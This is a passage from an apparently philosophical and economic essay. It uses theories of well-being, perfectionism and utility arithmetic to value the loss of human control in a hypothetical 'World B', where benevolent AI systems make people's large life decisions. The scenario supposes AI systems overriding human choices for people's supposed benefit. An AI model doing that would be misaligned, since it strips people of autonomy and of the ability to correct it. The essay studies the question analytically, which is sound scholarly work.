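Joseph Raz's theory gives a similar result. He held that well-being consists in the whole-hearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. According to Hooker, Raz thought people could pursue a goal whole-heartedly without having chosen it or being free to abandon it, as long as they control how they engage in it. Hana meets this condition because she decides how to treat a frightened spaniel. She still lacks a great deal of autonomy on Raz's separate account of it, which requires an adequate range of options and independence from others.

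A critic could go further and say that nothing counts unless the person chose it. Then almost nothing in World B would have value for the people there. But people hardly ever choose their brothers and sisters, who are often among the best things in their lives. Hooker describes a woman who resents a relationship for years before seeing that it was a blessing. He argues that the relationship added to her well-being all along, though her resentment took something away, and that this would be true even if she had never seen it as a blessing.

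Thomas Hurka distinguishes the claim that activities have no value without endorsement from the weaker claim that they have less. Choice might work in the second way, so that Ruth's forty years with her patients are worth somewhat more to her because she chose that life. A scorer who accepts this has to avoid counting the loss from a lack of choice twice, since the two points that achievement loses in the table may already reflect it.

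Parfit's condition favours World B. In the passage Arneson quotes, Parfit says that knowledge, rational activity and love have no value if they are entirely without pleasure, and that what is good for someone is to have these things while strongly wanting them. If autonomy has to meet the same condition, people in World B lose a good only if they want to run their own lives, so descendants who don't want to lose nothing. Preference-satisfaction theory gives the same result, which a list of goods was supposed to avoid.

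Treating autonomy as one good among several seems best. Hana's friendships and patients then count whether or not she chose the life that brought them, and the loss of control still counts as bad for people who have stopped wanting control.

### Who enforces the list

If people can be wrong about their own good, someone else may be right about it and want to act on that. Critics therefore fear that list theories lead to hard paternalism, which overrides even an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own benefit, as a seat-belt law does. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is not properly voluntary. World B looks like a very thorough example of hard paternalism.

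A list theorist can separate what is good for people from what others may force on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold that opera is good for everyone and that nobody may ever force anyone to attend. The objection therefore bears on what people might do with a list's score, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

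Arneson accepts hard paternalism in principle. One of his examples is a young man who wants to end his life over a disappointment he knows he would soon get past. Arneson also argues that people who choose badly tend to have worse lives and would gain most from protection, so opposing all paternalism favours those who already choose well. But he gives three reasons for restraint. Laws apply broadly, so they also restrict people who need no help. Publicly marking some people as bad choosers stigmatises them. Autonomy is also on the list of goods, so an intervention that reduces it can leave a person worse off overall.

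The first two reasons are much weaker in World B. AI systems that know each person well could tailor every decision, and if they decide for everyone, nobody stands out as a bad chooser. Everyone chooses badly compared with such systems, so Arneson's argument for protection extends to the whole population. The value of autonomy is the only remaining reason for the systems not to decide for people.

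*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* questions whether Arneson is entitled to that last reason. The objection is that he denies that a person's attitudes are necessary for something to benefit her, yet defines one item on the list, autonomy, in terms of goals she has adopted after reflection. Fletcher's account of friendship suggests a reply. Affection is part of friendship, but it doesn't follow that a person must approve of having friends to benefit from them. Similarly, a person's reflection can be part of autonomy even if she never considers whether autonomy is good for her.

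Suppose AI systems set out to give everyone more of what is on Hooker's list. They could introduce lonely people to each other and teach physics better than any school. But autonomy is also on the list, and each large decision they made for someone's benefit would take some of it away. If they gave autonomy enough weight, they would do best to return many of these decisions to people, which would end World B. If they worked from Fletcher's list instead, they would have much less reason to return them.

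## Scoring by the development and use of human abilities

Hooker's list of goods includes autonomy and Fletcher's doesn't, and a list by itself can't show which of them is right. Perfectionists try to explain why anything belongs on such a list. The traditional version, which Gilabert sets out in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, bases the explanation on capacities that are part of human nature. If deciding how to live is one of these capacities, people in World B have it but hardly ever use it.

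### Hurka, Bradford and Kraut

In his book *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka counts physical, theoretical and practical excellence as good. A gymnast has the physical kind, someone who understands the tides has the theoretical kind, and someone who successfully carries out a complicated plan has the practical kind.

In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas debate what makes games worth playing, and Hurka's half includes a rough way to score practical excellence. Each goal a person achieves earns one point, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose Ruth opened her own surgery. She first had to find premises and train a nurse, each of which took two smaller steps. The four steps earn one point each, the two projects earn three each and the surgery earns seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would earn only 7. The numbers are artificial, as Hurka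 says, but they reflect the idea that a larger plan takes more skill and can go wrong in more places. He scores knowledge in the same way, so knowing a law that explains many facts is worth more than knowing many unrelated facts.

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but it is for Jim, who has one arm. Winning the lottery isn't an achievement because it takes no competence. Forsberg and Skelton (2020), in *Achievement and Enhancement*, explain that by competence Bradford means having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result. Beliefs about the overall structure count for more than beliefs about details. Bradford thinks achievement is good because difficulty exercises the will and competence exercises reason, and both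 are characteristic human capacities.

In his 2017 lecture *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut holds that life goes best when adults regularly exercise their mature cognitive, emotional and social powers. He imagines a three-year-old who chooses an endless experience of eating chocolate cake. Her mistake is settling for something so narrow, and it would be the same mistake if the cake were real. But Kraut also thinks that everything good for a person is an experience, and that pleasure is only one part of experience. In his view, a music lover who hears Bach inside an experience machine is no worse off than one in a concert hall. So if Hana's forty years as a vet felt as rich as Ruth's, he has to call those years equally good. He can prefer Ruth's life only because choosing a career is itself an experience, and Hana never had it.

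### Better for the person, or only more excellent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes an excellent life from one that is high in well-being, since excellence can require people to sacrifice their own good. A surgeon who ruins her health and marriage while inventing an operation may lead an excellent life that is rather bad for her, so a score for well-being has to leave that excellence out.

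Some philosophers, including two whom Forsberg and Skelton discuss, claim that achievement benefits the achiever. Simon Keller thinks that anyone who achieves a goal is better off in that respect, and that the benefit increases with the productive effort it took. Douglas Portmore thinks achievements benefit people by redeeming what they gave up, such as evenings with their families. Portmore's account is more favorable to World B, because people who never had to give up much have little to redeem.

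We can test whether using an ability is good for the person who has it by asking what a father would want for his daughter's own sake. Suppose she has a gift for the violin and would be equally happy whether or not she developed it. Many fathers would still want her to develop it. Part of this may be pride, but a father who expected to die before she performed might want it just as much. This gives some support to the view that using the ability is good for her.

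### What AI systems leave people to do

Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) begin *Automation, work and the achievement gap* with his retirement and ask what other people might lose at work.

In their account, an achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person's own actions rather than luck produced it, if it took her more time and effort, and if she acted voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to weaken the first three, which leaves an "achievement gap". How much it weakens them depends on who does the planning. Engineers who design a car for robots to build keep most of the achievement. Warehouse workers who follow a route planned by an algorithm keep less of it, even if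 they work extremely hard, because they didn't plan the route.

World B applies the warehouse arrangement to whole lives, and Hurka's arithmetic gives a rough idea of what is lost. Suppose AI systems plan a new surgery and ask Hana to find the premises and train the nurse in her own way. She scores 10 points, compared with Ruth's 17. If the systems divide the work further and give her only the four small steps, she scores 4, though the same surgery opens in every case.

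But the score doesn't depend on whether someone chooses her own goals. If the systems told Hana to open a surgery and left everything else to her, she would also score 17. Danaher and Nyholm similarly point out that someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something. On these accounts, Hana's career is full of achievement even though it was assigned. Ruth also does the work of choosing, which means finding out what she is good at, comparing lives she has never led and committing herself to one. A perfectionist counts the loss of control mainly as a loss of this kind of thinking.

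Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people might take pride in what a team achieves, even if machines do the most important parts. This suggestion helps less if only the machines understand the plan. A laboratory technician in World B might help cure a disease without knowing what her samples were for. On Bradford's account, her share of the achievement would be small, because she lacks the beliefs about its structure that count most.

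AI systems have recently proved theorems that people had worked on for decades. A mathematician who studies such a proof until she understands it gains knowledge, which Hurka would rate highly if the proof connects several fields, but she has lost the chance to find the proof herself. Her theoretical excellence may therefore rise while her practical excellence falls. Something similar could happen to anyone in World B who uses the extra leisure to study.

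In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) finds two claims in Danaher and Nyholm's argument. The weaker claim is that automation may open achievement gaps in some places, and the stronger is that people may have fewer chances to achieve things on balance. World B clearly has gaps, but whether its people have fewer chances on balance depends on whether they keep their abilities and what else they find to do with them.

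### Skills that people stop using

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, uses the term "capacity-hostile environments" for settings in which AI gets in the way of people developing their capacities. People need practice and challenge, among other things, to develop a capacity. Ferdman also describes the will as a capacity that people need to develop the others. If that is right, a setting that keeps people from developing their will could also hinder their other capacities. For example, someone who has never had to persist with a hard decision might give up learning the cello sooner.

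Losing a skill isn't always bad for a person. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) objects to relying on a language model to choose whom to date, but not to using robot vacuum cleaners or pocket calculators. It proposes that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills". Deciding how to live seems a good candidate for such a skill.

The evidence that people are losing such skills is still thin. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed how people solve problems over three rounds of questions. The share who regarded AI as normal for routine work rose from 19 to 65 percent, and by the third round 74 percent consulted it on difficult problems. The study interprets this as erosion of skill, but these figures measure use, and people who use AI often may still be able to work without it. To show erosion, researchers would have to take the AI away and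 compare people's work with what they could do before. Krook, who compares skills to muscles, cites a study of wages and employment in more than 160 countries, but that study looked at falling demand for skilled production workers, not at whether their abilities had declined.

People make few large decisions, so they get little direct practice at them. A woman might choose an occupation three times in her life. Presumably she gets better at it by making smaller choices and living with the results, and World B leaves her plenty of small choices. Her judgement might therefore weaken less than the comparison with muscles suggests, though she would have little use for it.

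### Games in place of necessary work

People in World B could also look for difficulty elsewhere. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts a rule against carrying it there because she wants to play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game. Suits thought games would be everyone's main pursuit in a utopia. One of his characters could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry, because that takes more skill. By Suits's definition, learning Greek when machines translate it perfectly is also a sort of game.

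Later writers have applied the idea to AI. Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) defends a life of games as a good future for people without work. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where technology makes human effort unnecessary and suggests that people there could adopt artificial purposes.

Hurka argues that good games are valuable because they are difficult, just as other difficult activities are. People who play for love of the game also enjoy the difficulty itself, and he thinks that enjoying something good for what makes it good is a further good. Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both play and achievement. If Tasioulas is right, games could make World B delightful without replacing what people lost at work, much as a new friendship doesn't replace a lost vocation.

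Even Hurka thinks games are a lesser good in one respect. He compares political work that frees a nation from oppression with winning an equally difficult chess tournament, and he considers the political work better as an activity because it produces something good. If people could cure every disease by pushing a button, they could still go through the steps of medicine as a game, but doing so would never cure anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill.

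Hurka doesn't conclude that such a world would be worse overall. He cites G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could contain no compassion for real pain, since it would contain no pain. Letting vets feel useful is not a good reason to keep animals ill.

If machines in World A could treat animals as well as Ruth does, her work would be as much of a game as Hana's. But people in World A would still have to decide where to live, what to do with their lives and what laws to have, and the results would depend on what they decided. A town in World B could hold a mock parliament with serious speeches and close votes, but the AI systems would decide where to put the new drains. Games can therefore make up for lost work better than for lost control over such decisions.

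The largest games also require control over one's own life. A climber who wants to spend five years in the mountains has to be able to move there. In World B she can move only if the systems send her, and if they calculate that she would be better off as a physiotherapist, she can climb only at weekends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a stronger complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*. He discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where healthy and wealthy people live for about four hundred years under kindly superintelligences called Minds. Yudkowsky objects that the Culture's very complicated games have no lasting consequences for the players' lives. He also thinks that people need to be needed, and that small roles any Mind could fill better won't meet this need.

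That seems too demanding. A girl may want her father to teach her to swim, even though an instructor would do it better, and no machine can replace him if she wants him in particular. People in World B could need one another in many similar ways. Lee Sedol's despair also had a special cause, since he had been the best Go player in the world and could not be again. Go was as difficult as before, and most players never had any prospect of being the best.

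### When the outcome depends on the person

In another post, *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky tries to say when a person's own efforts make a difference. In his example, one AI makes sure that a woman has at least $1 million. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. If she had done nothing, it would have given her the whole million. A second AI gives her $1 million whatever she does, and leaves her to earn what she can.

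| | She works | She does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First AI tops her up to $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Second AI always gives $1 million | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The first AI gives her far less money than the second, but her work doesn't change how much she ends up with. With the second, each dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. So an AI can help generously and still let people's choices have real effects. Yudkowsky suggests giving people a better world with stable rules they can understand and plan around, instead of constant intervention.

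A perfectionist needn't require that every outcome depend on the person. Suppose a trainee surgeon operates while a senior colleague stands ready to take over. The patient would have recovered either way, but the trainee still did the operation and used her skill. She misses only the extra value Hurka finds in good results that would not have existed otherwise. Hana is in the same position if AI systems would step in whenever she made a mistake.

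Perfectionism therefore probably favours World A, since people there use their reason on larger plans and more of the results depend on what they do. World A's advantage is larger for someone who would use that freedom than for someone who would drift into the nearest job and stay there. A devoted cellist in World B may well score higher than the drifter in World A, because perfectionists give credit for using abilities, not for having the chance to use them. On Kraut's account the two worlds are even closer, since the cellist's experience is equally rich in both.

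### Which abilities, and whose lives

This verdict assumes that making large decisions is one of the abilities that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether any account of human nature can both explain what is good for people and give plausible results. Lying and holding grudges are characteristically human, but nobody thinks people should practise them for their own good. A perfectionist who leaves them out because they are bad is still relying on a list of goods.

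Bradford adds the will to the list of human capacities, where earlier perfectionists had overlooked it, partly because it explains why achievement is good. Someone else could add the ability to trust and delegate, which is about as characteristic of humans as anything, and claim that World B shows it at its best. The founders of World B did exercise that ability, but their grandchildren don't, because they never decided to trust anyone.

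Perfectionism can also seem elitist. In the extreme version associated with Nietzsche, only the greatest people count. In a milder version, someone who develops their abilities twice as far counts for more than twice as much. A scorer can reject both versions and average development over everyone. Bradford also applies the idea of achievement to subsistence farmers and stay-at-home parents as well as to rich businesspeople.

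Disability raises a harder problem, and the answer depends partly on what "difficult" means. Bradford measures difficulty by how much effort a task takes the particular person, so Jim gets credit for tying his shoelaces. The violinist Jascha Heifetz gets none for playing Paganini's caprices, if he really plays them without effort. According to Forsberg and Skelton, Hasko von Kriegstein instead calls a task difficult if most adults of average ability would probably fail at it. By that definition, Heifetz does very well and Jim does badly.

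Neither definition works for a woman whose disability prevents her from making any plans, but who loves music and her sister's company. A score that counted only planning and achievement would rate her life as poor, which is hard to believe if she is happy. Unlike her, people in World B have an ability that they can't fully use, but her case is still a good reason not to score anyone by abilities alone.

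Strict perfectionism also has trouble accounting for pleasure. It implies that a warm afternoon in the garden is worth nothing, and that a migraine is bad only because it prevents activities such as reading. Hurka counts pleasure in good activities, but this still excludes the pleasure of an afternoon in the garden. Kraut counts pleasure as one part of good experience. It seems more plausible to treat the use of abilities as one contributor to well-being, alongside pleasure and friendship, than as the whole of it.

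### Measuring abilities without rewarding hardship

Existing surveys of flourishing would mostly miss the difference between Ruth and Hana. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes judging AI by its effects on flourishing, and starts from six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People in World B could do well in all six, so a perfectionist would have to measure other things.

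| What to measure | What World B would probably show | How the measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skills people keep, tested without AI help | Good results in crafts, sport and study, weaker ones in large decisions | It gives credit for skills that nobody has any reason to keep |
| Decisions people make for themselves | Many small ones and almost no large ones | A hundred choices of breakfast cereal could outweigh one choice of career |
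| Difficulty people overcome | As much as they choose to take on | It gives credit for pain and drudgery |

The problem with measuring difficulty is the most serious. If effort is always good, washing clothes by hand is good for people too. Bradford accepts that it has some value and points out that many people bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better. On her view, the difficulty gives us some reason to wash clothes by hand, but we have more reason to spend the time on more valuable achievements.

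Forsberg and Skelton reply with the case of Tony, whose headache makes it harder to write his paper. He can take a pill for it. The extra effort doesn't seem to give him any reason to refuse the pill, even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. Bradford could answer that some sources of difficulty, such as the complexity of a problem, are worth having and that pain isn't. A scorer would then need to sort good sources of difficulty from bad ones, which is a large part of what the theory was supposed to do.

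Sukaina Hirji's account, which Forsberg and Skelton also discuss, avoids some of this trouble. She drops effort and asks whether an activity tests the limits of a person's reason, creativity or physical ability. Tony's headache makes him suffer but doesn't make his argument more ambitious, so it adds no credit, while Heifetz gets credit for playing Paganini.

The choice of measure affects the comparison because people in World A consume a fifth as much and probably do more of their own chores. Counting effort would give World A extra points for chores such as scrubbing ovens, while Hirji's test would give it extra points only for activities like working out what to do with one's life or how to run a town.

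## Turning the loss of control into a number

World B leads World A by 0.4 units of flow utility when γ = 2, and by 1.61 under log utility. To tell whether the loss of control outweighs that lead, we have to express the loss in the same units. None of the theories of well-being supplies a figure, so any number will be partly a judgement, but some ways of choosing it are much better than others.

### What ū already includes

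Jones sets ū to match what present-day Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. Those Americans have a good deal of control over their lives, so ū already includes whatever that control is worth to them.

Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. We could ask her what she would pay to avoid the same risk if AI systems were going to make all her large decisions from now on. If she would still pay $1,000, control adds nothing to the value of her life and ū can stay at 7. If she would pay only $900, and a dollar matters as much to her as before, a year of that life is worth 5.4 instead of 6, so ū should be 6.4. With γ = 2, World A and World B tie if she would pay about $933. An economist who uses 7 for both worlds assumes she would still pay $1,000.

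A defender of the score could reply that people pay to avoid death mainly because they fear dying or have children to raise, and that neither motive would weaken if AI systems chose their jobs. If that is true, the figure of six is a poor measure of how good people's lives are in any world, which is a bigger problem for the score than the one about control.

The correction could also favour World B. Jones's ū comes from lives that include commuting, insomnia over money and family quarrels about who will look after an elderly parent. If AI systems took some of that away, it might be right to raise ū for World B on that account and lower it for the loss of control. The numbers below are for the case where control and consumption are the only differences between the worlds.

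### Subtracting a fixed loss

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount, D, from flow utility for every year that people live without control. World A overtakes World B when D is larger than World B's lead:

γ = 2: (ū − 1/10) − (ū − 1/2) = 0.4

Log utility: (ū + log 10) − (ū + log 2) = log 5 ≈ 1.61

Since ū cancels, these thresholds don't depend on how much people value being alive.

We can translate D into days of life. A year today scores 6, so a D of 0.4 is worth 0.4/6 of a year, or about 24 days. Someone with 40 years left would give up two years and eight months of life to keep control. Under log utility the threshold D is 1.61, which is about 98 days a year, or nearly eleven years out of 40. A D of 0.4 with γ = 2 is as bad as losing 29 percent of today's consumption, and a D of 1.61 under log utility is as bad as losing 80 percent. We can easily imagine many people accepting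 the smaller loss to keep running their own lives, but it is much harder to imagine them accepting the larger one.

We can also measure D by the extra consumption that would make up for it. The table shows how much consumption someone with today's average would need after losing control to be as well off as before.

| D | Consumption needed, γ = 2 | Consumption needed, log utility |
|---|---|---|
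| 0.25 | 1.3 times today's | 1.3 times today's |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | No amount is enough | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 | No amount is enough | 4.5 times |
| 3 | No amount is enough | 20 times |

When γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, so consumption can't make up for a loss of 1 or more, whereas under log utility enough consumption can make up for any loss. This difference comes from the shape of the utility curve, not from anything special about control. With γ = 2, money also couldn't make up for chronic pain that lowered utility by more than one unit a year.

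A loss that no amount of wealth can offset may still be far smaller than the loss from extinction. With γ = 2 and D = 1.5, World B scores 5.4, about the same as life today on five eighths of average consumption. It would score as low as extinction only if D reached 6.9, or 8.30 under log utility. So an economist who values permanent loss of control the same as extinction is making a very strong assumption about people who are otherwise comfortable.

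These scores also set a limit on the risk of extinction a society should accept to keep control. Suppose it will certainly get World B unless it tries for World A, and trying carries some risk of extinction. With γ = 2, it should accept a risk of up to 17 percent if D is 1.5, and up to about 5 percent if D is 0.75.

D can differ between people. If a third of people lose 1.5 and the rest lose nothing, the average is 0.5, which is enough to put World A ahead with γ = 2. The average can also fall over time if people born in World B lose less than those who remember running their own lives.

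### Four other corrections

An economist could instead multiply World B's utility by a factor below 1, much as health economists count a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. World A scores higher than World B if the factor is below 0.94 with γ = 2, or below 0.81 with log utility. Multiplying by a factor makes the loss larger for people whose lives are otherwise better. That would be right if control makes wealth more useful, as it does for someone who can decide where to build her house.

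But multiplying gives the wrong result for very poor people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes a tenth of today's average scores −3. Multiplying by 0.9 raises this to −2.7, so taking away her control would count as a benefit.

A different approach is to combine utility and control so that neither can fully replace the other. One formula that does this is a weighted geometric average:

score = u(c)^(1−w) × a^w

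Here a is the share of control that people keep, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on control. If people in World A keep all of it and people in World B keep half, World A scores higher when w is above 8 percent with γ = 2, or above 24 percent under log utility. If people in World B keep only a tenth, the required weights fall to 2.5 and 9 percent. If they keep none, World B scores zero, the same as extinction, for any weight above zero. A comfortable society whose people still choose their dinner and friends would therefore also score zero if an economist decided that those choices don't count as control.

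Setting a minimum level of control avoids the need for weights. Any world below the minimum ranks below every world that meets it. If the minimum includes choosing one's own occupation, World B falls below it. But World A would then rank higher even if its people consumed only a fifth of what people consume today, a level that scores 2 with γ = 2.

A strict minimum looks even worse when choices involve risk. Extinction also leaves people without control, and if we treat it and World B as equal failures, a 1 percent chance of World A and a 99 percent chance of extinction would be better than World B for certain, which hardly anyone would accept. A minimum works better as a limit on what governments may do to people, like a ban on slavery, than as a measure of how well people's lives go.

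The remaining option is to report control separately. World B's entry could list its consumption score of 6.9 and state that people make the small decisions, AI systems make the large ones, and nobody can reverse the arrangement. Readers with different theories of well-being could then weigh these facts themselves. But anyone choosing between the worlds must still decide how much weight to give control. A person who accepts γ = 2 and picks World A for the sake of people's well-being is acting as if D were above 0.4.

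| Correction | When World A wins, γ = 2 | When World A wins, log utility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract D | D above 0.4 | D above 1.61 | Treats the loss as equally large at every level of wealth |
| Multiply by a factor | Factor below 0.94 | Factor below 0.81 | Improves scores that are below zero |
| Geometric average, half of control kept | Weight above 8 percent | Weight above 24 percent | Needs a scale of control with a meaningful zero |
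| Minimum level | World B is below it | World B is below it | Ignores how much people gain in exchange |
| Report separately | Up to the reader | Up to the reader | Leaves the weight unstated |

Subtracting D seems the best way to compare World A with World B, with a separate description of control next to the result. People can understand a loss of 24 days a year and argue about it, and subtraction gives sensible answers for poor people as well as rich ones.

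### Asking people for the weights

The most direct way to find D is to ask people what they would give up. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues developed a method for this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014). They worried that when governments publish several measures of well-being without weights, users make up their own weights. So they had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of imaginary options. The options in each pair differed in two to six aspects of life, such as health or freedom, over the next four years, and were otherwise equal. A computer picked the aspects at random, which let the researchers estimate how strongly each one affected people's choices.

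When people chose for themselves, having many options in life and the freedom to choose among them ranked ninth out of 108 aspects, two places above life satisfaction. Power over other people came last. When people voted on imaginary national policies, having options and the freedom to choose among them ranked first of the 108. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which was not among the 108, scored even higher. Freedom of speech and political participation ranked far above GDP growth and GDP per person.

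This is good evidence that Americans today don't regard personal or collective control as worthless, but it doesn't give us D. "Many options" partly describes what money buys, which World B has plenty of. Freedom from corruption may count in World B's favour, since the AI systems there take no bribes. Rankings also varied with age, and freedom to choose came fifth among people over 45 but thirty-fifth among younger people.

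The weights also apply only to small changes from people's present lives, as Benjamin and colleagues stress, but World B is a very large change. If each extra bit of a good matters less the more of it people have, today's weights will understate a large loss of control and overstate a large gain in wealth. We could then trust the weights if they ranked World B below life today, but not if they ranked it above.

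*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer survey that measures the changes more precisely. People rated their own lives from 0 to 100 on each of 126 aspects, then chose between changes of one to eight points. The main estimates use about 574,000 choices by 896 people. Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect, while a point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average.

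One of the aspects was "your sense of control over your life". This comes closer to what we need, although AI systems might give people a sense of control without actual control. People in the survey also differed greatly in what they valued, and age, sex and income explained little of the difference. An average D would therefore describe many people badly.

The choice of units is another difficulty. Benjamin and colleagues point out that whether people value grapes or watermelons more may depend on whether we count by the piece or by the pound. Their ranking hardly changed when they used standard deviations instead of points. But to score World B, we also need to know how many points of control its people have lost, and we can't learn that from a survey of present-day Americans.

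To turn such results into D, researchers would have to include consumption among the things people trade. Suppose, to invent an example, that people would accept one point less control in return for 1 percent more consumption. At today's level, 1 percent more consumption adds about 0.01 to flow utility for any γ, so a point of control is also worth about 0.01. If World B lowered people's control from 70 points to 20, D would be 0.5. That would put World A ahead with γ = 2, but not under log utility. This calculation applies answers about changes of at most eight points to a loss of fifty, and the true D would be higher if people minded losing the later points more.

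Researchers can also estimate weights without asking anyone to choose. *The value of health* models people's happiness and life satisfaction as a sum of terms, including one for the logarithm of income and one for health. The model shows how much extra income would make up for poor health. We could treat control the same way. If losing control lowered satisfaction by 0.3 points, and one unit of log income raised it by 0.2, D under log utility would be 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and people would need 4.5 times their income to make up for the loss. If one unit of log income raised satisfaction by only 0.1, D would be 3, and they would need 20 times their income. The result depends as much on how well researchers have measured the effect of money as on what they learn about control.

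### Two proposals from 2026

Some recent writers want to replace consumption-based scores altogether. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a number that regulators could use to decide how much automation to allow. The number is the product of scores for agency, well-being and economic stability, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

The formula defines agency by how much of the time freed by automation goes to family and rest, how many people have jobs, and whether wages are high enough to live on. Despite the name, it doesn't take into account who makes the decisions. Suppose everyone in World B has a well-paid job, works 20 hours a week less than people do now, and divides the free time equally between family and rest. Agency would be 1, the same as for a fully employed society today, and the well-being score would rise from 1 to about 2.3. Kandasamy designed the measure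 to detect job losses and inequality, and it may be useful for that, but it can't detect the loss of control in World B.

In one of Kandasamy's experiments, AI agents in a simulated economy with high inequality learned by trial and error to raise the overall score. They automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week. Agency fell from about 0.95 to about 0.7 because wages no longer covered the cost of living, but the extra free time more than made up for this in the formula, and the score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. The experiment shows that even when goods are multiplied together, a gain in one can make up for a large loss in another, as long as neither gets close to zero.

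*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) presents Flourishing Value Theory, in which something has value if it makes a lasting difference to what people and communities can do and be, compared with what would have happened without it. Ruan deliberately offers no equation. Instead, assessors describe the difference in a profile that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, as well as agency and the distribution of gains and losses. They may add a single score for a particular decision, but the profile takes priority.

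Ruan's theory also sets minimums that gains elsewhere can't offset. They include meaningful consent, the ability to leave an arrangement, and the right to appeal to a human being. People in World B can't leave or appeal to a human, so World B fails however rich they are. The theory therefore counts the loss that Kandasamy's formula leaves out.

It can't be used to work out how large the loss is, or how much risk of extinction people should accept to avoid it. Ruan leaves measurement for later and wants weights and minimums to have democratic and professional support. That is sensible for public policy, but if people who no longer wanted control voted to remove the minimum, the vote would not make their lives better. The theory also counts fairness and limits on environmental damage, so a low rating for World B would not by itself show that anyone there has a worse life.

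### Averaging over theories

Someone unsure which theory of well-being is right could estimate D under each and average the estimates, weighting each by how likely its theory seems. The figures in this example are invented.

| Theory | Probability | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference-satisfaction theory | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Objective-list theory or perfectionism | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
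| Average | | | 0.75 |

With γ = 2, World B now scores 6.15, which is lower than World A's 6.5. Under log utility, World B still scores higher, with 7.55 against World A's 6.69.

The result with γ = 2 is fairly robust. If we keep preference-satisfaction theory at 0.3 and move probability from the last group to hedonism, World A stays ahead until the last group's probability falls to about one in six. Under log utility, World B is ahead for any set of probabilities, because even the largest loss in the table is below 1.61. A reader could therefore settle every dispute about well-being and still need a view on γ to know which world is better. If we also average over γ, with an average D of 0.75, World B is ahead when log utility has more than about a 29 percent chance of being right and γ = 2 has the rest.

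These sums assume that a unit of D means the same thing in every theory, which may not be true. We can't derive from hedonism or objective-list theory how many units of pleasure equal a unit of friendship or autonomy. As a workaround, the table assigns a year of life today a value of 6 under every theory, so a D of 1.5 means that losing control destroys a quarter of that value.

But a list theorist might think life today is worth twice as much as a hedonist does, because it contains goods the hedonist doesn't count. A quarter of 12 is 3, so the average D rises to 1.35. If she instead thinks life today is worth half as much, because most people's lives lack important goods, the average falls to 0.45. With γ = 2, World A still wins, but only narrowly. Neither choice of scale is obviously wrong.

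Extreme theories cause more trouble because they can dominate the average. A 1 percent chance that losing control is a loss of 100 units would add 1 to the average, more than all the theories in the table combined. We could prevent this by giving each theory votes for a world in proportion to its probability. With γ = 2, World A would win by 70 percent to 30, and under log utility World B would win unanimously. Voting doesn't require common units, but it gives two equally probable theories the same influence even if the choice hardly matters on one and matters enormously on the other.

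The table also uses u(c) as the value of consumption under every theory, though hedonists and list theorists do not accept that measure. Scoring both worlds completely under each theory and then averaging the differences would be better. That takes more work, and World B's lead from consumption might shrink or disappear even before any deduction for the loss of control.

### Mistakes to look for

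Double counting is probably the easiest mistake to make. An economist might subtract one amount for lost autonomy, another for weaker achievement and a third for lower self-respect, when all three partly describe the same loss. Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking people what they would give up for more control and more self-respect together, and comparing that with the sum of what they would give up for each alone. If the combined figure is clearly smaller, the two overlap. Risk can also be counted twice. The danger that AI systems might turn cruel belongs in the probability of a bad outcome, so it should not also raise D for a World B in which they stay kind.

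Decimal places can make these estimates look more certain than they are. Jones's figure of six depends on valuing a life at $10 million. If a life were worth $5 million, a year of life would be worth about three years of consumption. With γ = 2, World A would still overtake World B at a D of 0.4, but that loss would equal 49 days a year instead of 24, and the factor at which the worlds tie would fall from 0.94 to 0.90. A range for D, with the point at which the ranking changes, is more informative than a single estimate.

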